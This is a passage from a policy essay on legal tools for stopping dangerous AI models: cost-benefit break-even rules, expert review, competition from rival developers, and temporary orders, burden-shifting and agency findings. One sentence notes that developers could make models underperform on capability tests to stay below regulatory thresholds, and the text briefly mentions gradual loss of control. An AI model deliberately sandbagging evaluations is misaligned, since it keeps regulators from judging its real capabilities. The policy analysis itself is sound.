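Halting a technology means losing its benefits, and even a small benefit can outweigh a very small risk if everyone receives the benefit. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics uses the Large Hadron Collider as an example. If switching it on had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying humanity, the risk would be worth taking as long as the collider otherwise made every life about a billionth better. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk of extinction from AI would be worth taking if AI otherwise made lives a little over 1% better. A 10% risk would require an improvement of about 11%, and many people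 in the AI industry expect much larger improvements.

One weakness of this argument is that it treats the choice as now or never. Suppose AI would make every year of life 10% better, and the average person has 40 years left. Each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a current year from a year's delay, and 44 current years from extinction. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 440. That reduction would be easy to achieve if researchers could use the extra year to fix a known fault, but hard if nobody knew what to do with it.

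Posner also doubts that people in rich countries would gain much welfare from consuming more than they already do, so he would be reluctant to accept a greater risk of catastrophe to let them consume more. This argument is fair when the benefits of AI are cheaper entertainment or faster office work, but much less convincing when they are new medicines or go to people who are still poor.

A precaution can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. For example, an order that denied security engineers the best models might leave hospitals vulnerable to attackers using slightly worse ones. The *e* in the break-even rule would then be negative, so no probability could justify the order.

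### Judges and officials

Judges know little about how AI models work, and each side can hire experts who will support its case. Posner's solution was to involve more experts through a "science court" to review dangerous government research (Slate, *Risky Business*) and a permanent advisory body to inform public debate (Environmental Law Institute, *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*).

A legislature can decide what probability of mass death it will tolerate, and experts appointed by the court, like those who looked for fibres in Lake Superior, can estimate whether a model's risk exceeds it. The judge would then check whether the estimate had a sound basis, as judges already do for pollution. Slate's reviewer objected that experts can't settle such disputes, because people disagree about what makes a risk bad. Some care most about its probability, and others about its severity or whether it would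 hurt children. The reviewer argued that only political negotiation can resolve that disagreement. This is a good reason to leave the choice of threshold to the legislature, but it doesn't prevent experts from assessing the evidence.

If a judge turns away a claim for lack of expertise in the subject, the developer decides the question instead. The developer knows more than the judge but has a large financial interest in the answer.

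Vague powers can also be abused. An official who can stop any model that poses "catastrophic risk" could use that power to punish a company that criticised the government, or to protect one that donated to it. A numerical trigger such as computing power is harder to abuse, but it is a poor measure of danger. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission designate models below its computing threshold. Kierans and colleagues note that it is unclear what would lead the Commission to do so, beyond a model's size and its number of business users.

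The best protection against abuse is probably procedural. The law could require an official to publish the evidence and give reasons, and the order could lapse after a fixed time unless a court renewed it. An abusive order could still badly hurt a company within a few weeks. But a government that wants to hurt a company can already use tax audits, contracts and export rules.

### A rival that builds it anyway

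If a court stops one developer, another may build the same system a few months later. The break-even rule can reflect this with a lower *e*. If an order halves the risk from a developer that accounts for a tenth of the total, it removes only a twentieth of the whole risk, so the required probability rises from 2% to 20%. If the order removed 1% of the risk, a $100 billion measure would break even only if the disaster were certain.

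This is a serious objection to a long halt ordered by a single state. It is weaker against an order to isolate hacking tests, because a rival's existence doesn't make one company's careless testing safer. A short delay may also be useful if the leading developer is far enough ahead. If competitors are a year behind, a six-month delay may give it time to fix a fault before anyone else reaches the same point.

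Competition is also a reason to regulate the whole industry. Kierans and colleagues argue that it encourages developers to advance capabilities at the expense of safety. Each developer might be willing to slow down if the others had to, and a law could require that of every company within a country's jurisdiction. It couldn't bind developers abroad, so its value would depend partly on how far behind they were and whether their governments would agree to similar limits.

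### Five ways to change the law

The proposals differ most clearly in how they treat false alarms. Suppose a developer plans to let anyone download a model in three months, but its own tests suggest that the model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. A year later, independent biologists establish that the help would have failed at a step the tests didn't cover.

| Change | Existing support | More likely error | Result of this false alarm |
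|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the last chance to prevent harm as "imminent" | American waste law on delayed illness | Acting too early | A delay that could continue indefinitely |
| Adopt an explicit sliding scale | The lead case and German danger law | Acting on weak claims of vast harm | A restriction until better evidence lowers the estimate |
| Make the developer prove safety above a capability level | Telstra and product approvals | Keeping safe models off the market | A delay until the developer disproves the danger |
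| Issue temporary orders with review dates | Preliminary injunctions | Letting an order lapse too soon | A delay of limited length |
| Let an agency make an endangerment finding | American clean air law | Acting too late | Rules that may outlast the mistake |

The ordinary meaning of "imminent" fits a fire better than a virus that somebody might make next year. A court could instead ask whether this is the last chance to prevent the harm. The First Circuit's reasoning about slow-developing cancers came close to this test. The Model Penal Code's rule on self-defence similarly requires that force be immediately necessary, but does not require that the attack be about to happen.

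The last chance to prevent harm from a downloadable model is easy to identify because nobody can recall the copies after release. A judge could therefore act before release even if no attacker had appeared. Nobody can date the last chance to prevent a slow loss of control, so campaigners could claim every year that it was about to pass. The new reading would change only the timing requirement. Plaintiffs who already had to show that harm was likely would still have to do so.

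A sliding scale would change the probability requirement, and legislators could write the break-even rule into a statute together with a minimum standard of evidence. They should expect many false alarms. If courts issued 100 orders at exactly the 2% threshold, on average 98 would target disasters that were never going to happen, and the orders would prevent one of the two real disasters. At $100 billion each, the 100 orders would cost $10 trillion, the same as the loss they prevented. The rule would be working as intended, but voters who had seen dozens of costly orders and no catastrophe might well abolish it.

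Moving the burden of proof to the developer would help where the developer holds most of the evidence. As in the Telstra case, the burden would move only if there were scientific evidence of a serious threat, which could come from testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The developer would then have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Kierans and colleagues think regulators can adapt this tool from nuclear power.

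What the developer must prove is as important as who bears the burden of proof, because nobody could prove that a catastrophe was impossible. A careful company might be able to prove that it had blocked every known route to the virus and that independent testers had failed to get past its filters. Developers would also have a reason to make their models perform badly in tests to stay below the level, so someone else should run the tests. If the burden applied only at release, it would not cover dangers during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

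Temporary orders are the closest legal equivalent of Sunstein's option. A judge could forbid the download for six months, order independent tests like the river study in the mercury case, and set a hearing date. In the two-period example, blocking a harmless model for a year costs $20 billion, while banning it permanently costs $200 billion. The order should specify what the testers must find out, because a delay has no benefit if it produces no new information.

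The judge would also have to decide in advance what happens if the tests are inconclusive. If the order ends automatically, the public bears the risk. If it continues, a temporary order can become a permanent ban without anyone having proved a danger. As a compromise, the judge could allow one extension on the original evidence and require new evidence for any further extension. If people could stop the harm once it began, the order should end without an extension.

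An agency finding would suit dangers that build up across many companies. Congress could tell an agency to decide whether certain AI capabilities endanger public health or safety, and to regulate them if they do. The lead case shows how much discretion this could give an agency to act on incomplete evidence. Carpenter and colleagues offer a way to build the record for such a finding, in which decision-makers would summarise what the story-writers and underwriters had produced about several kinds of risk at once.

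Congress would need to define the agency's power clearly, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. The process could also be too slow. In 1999, campaigners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, and the EPA made its endangerment finding ten years later. AI developers release new models every few months. In the false-alarm example, the agency might not finish its finding until after the biologists had shown the model to be harmless, and it would then need another long procedure to withdraw the rules.

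A legislature could combine several of these changes. The agency could set the capability level in advance, and a developer whose model reached it would have to present a safety case before making the model downloadable. If the developer tried to release the model without doing so, a judge could grant a temporary order blocking the release without proof that an attack was likely. This would work best for biological misuse, where people can test a model's abilities and the moment of release is clear. It would help less with gradual loss of control, because researchers would first have to agree on which capability to measure.
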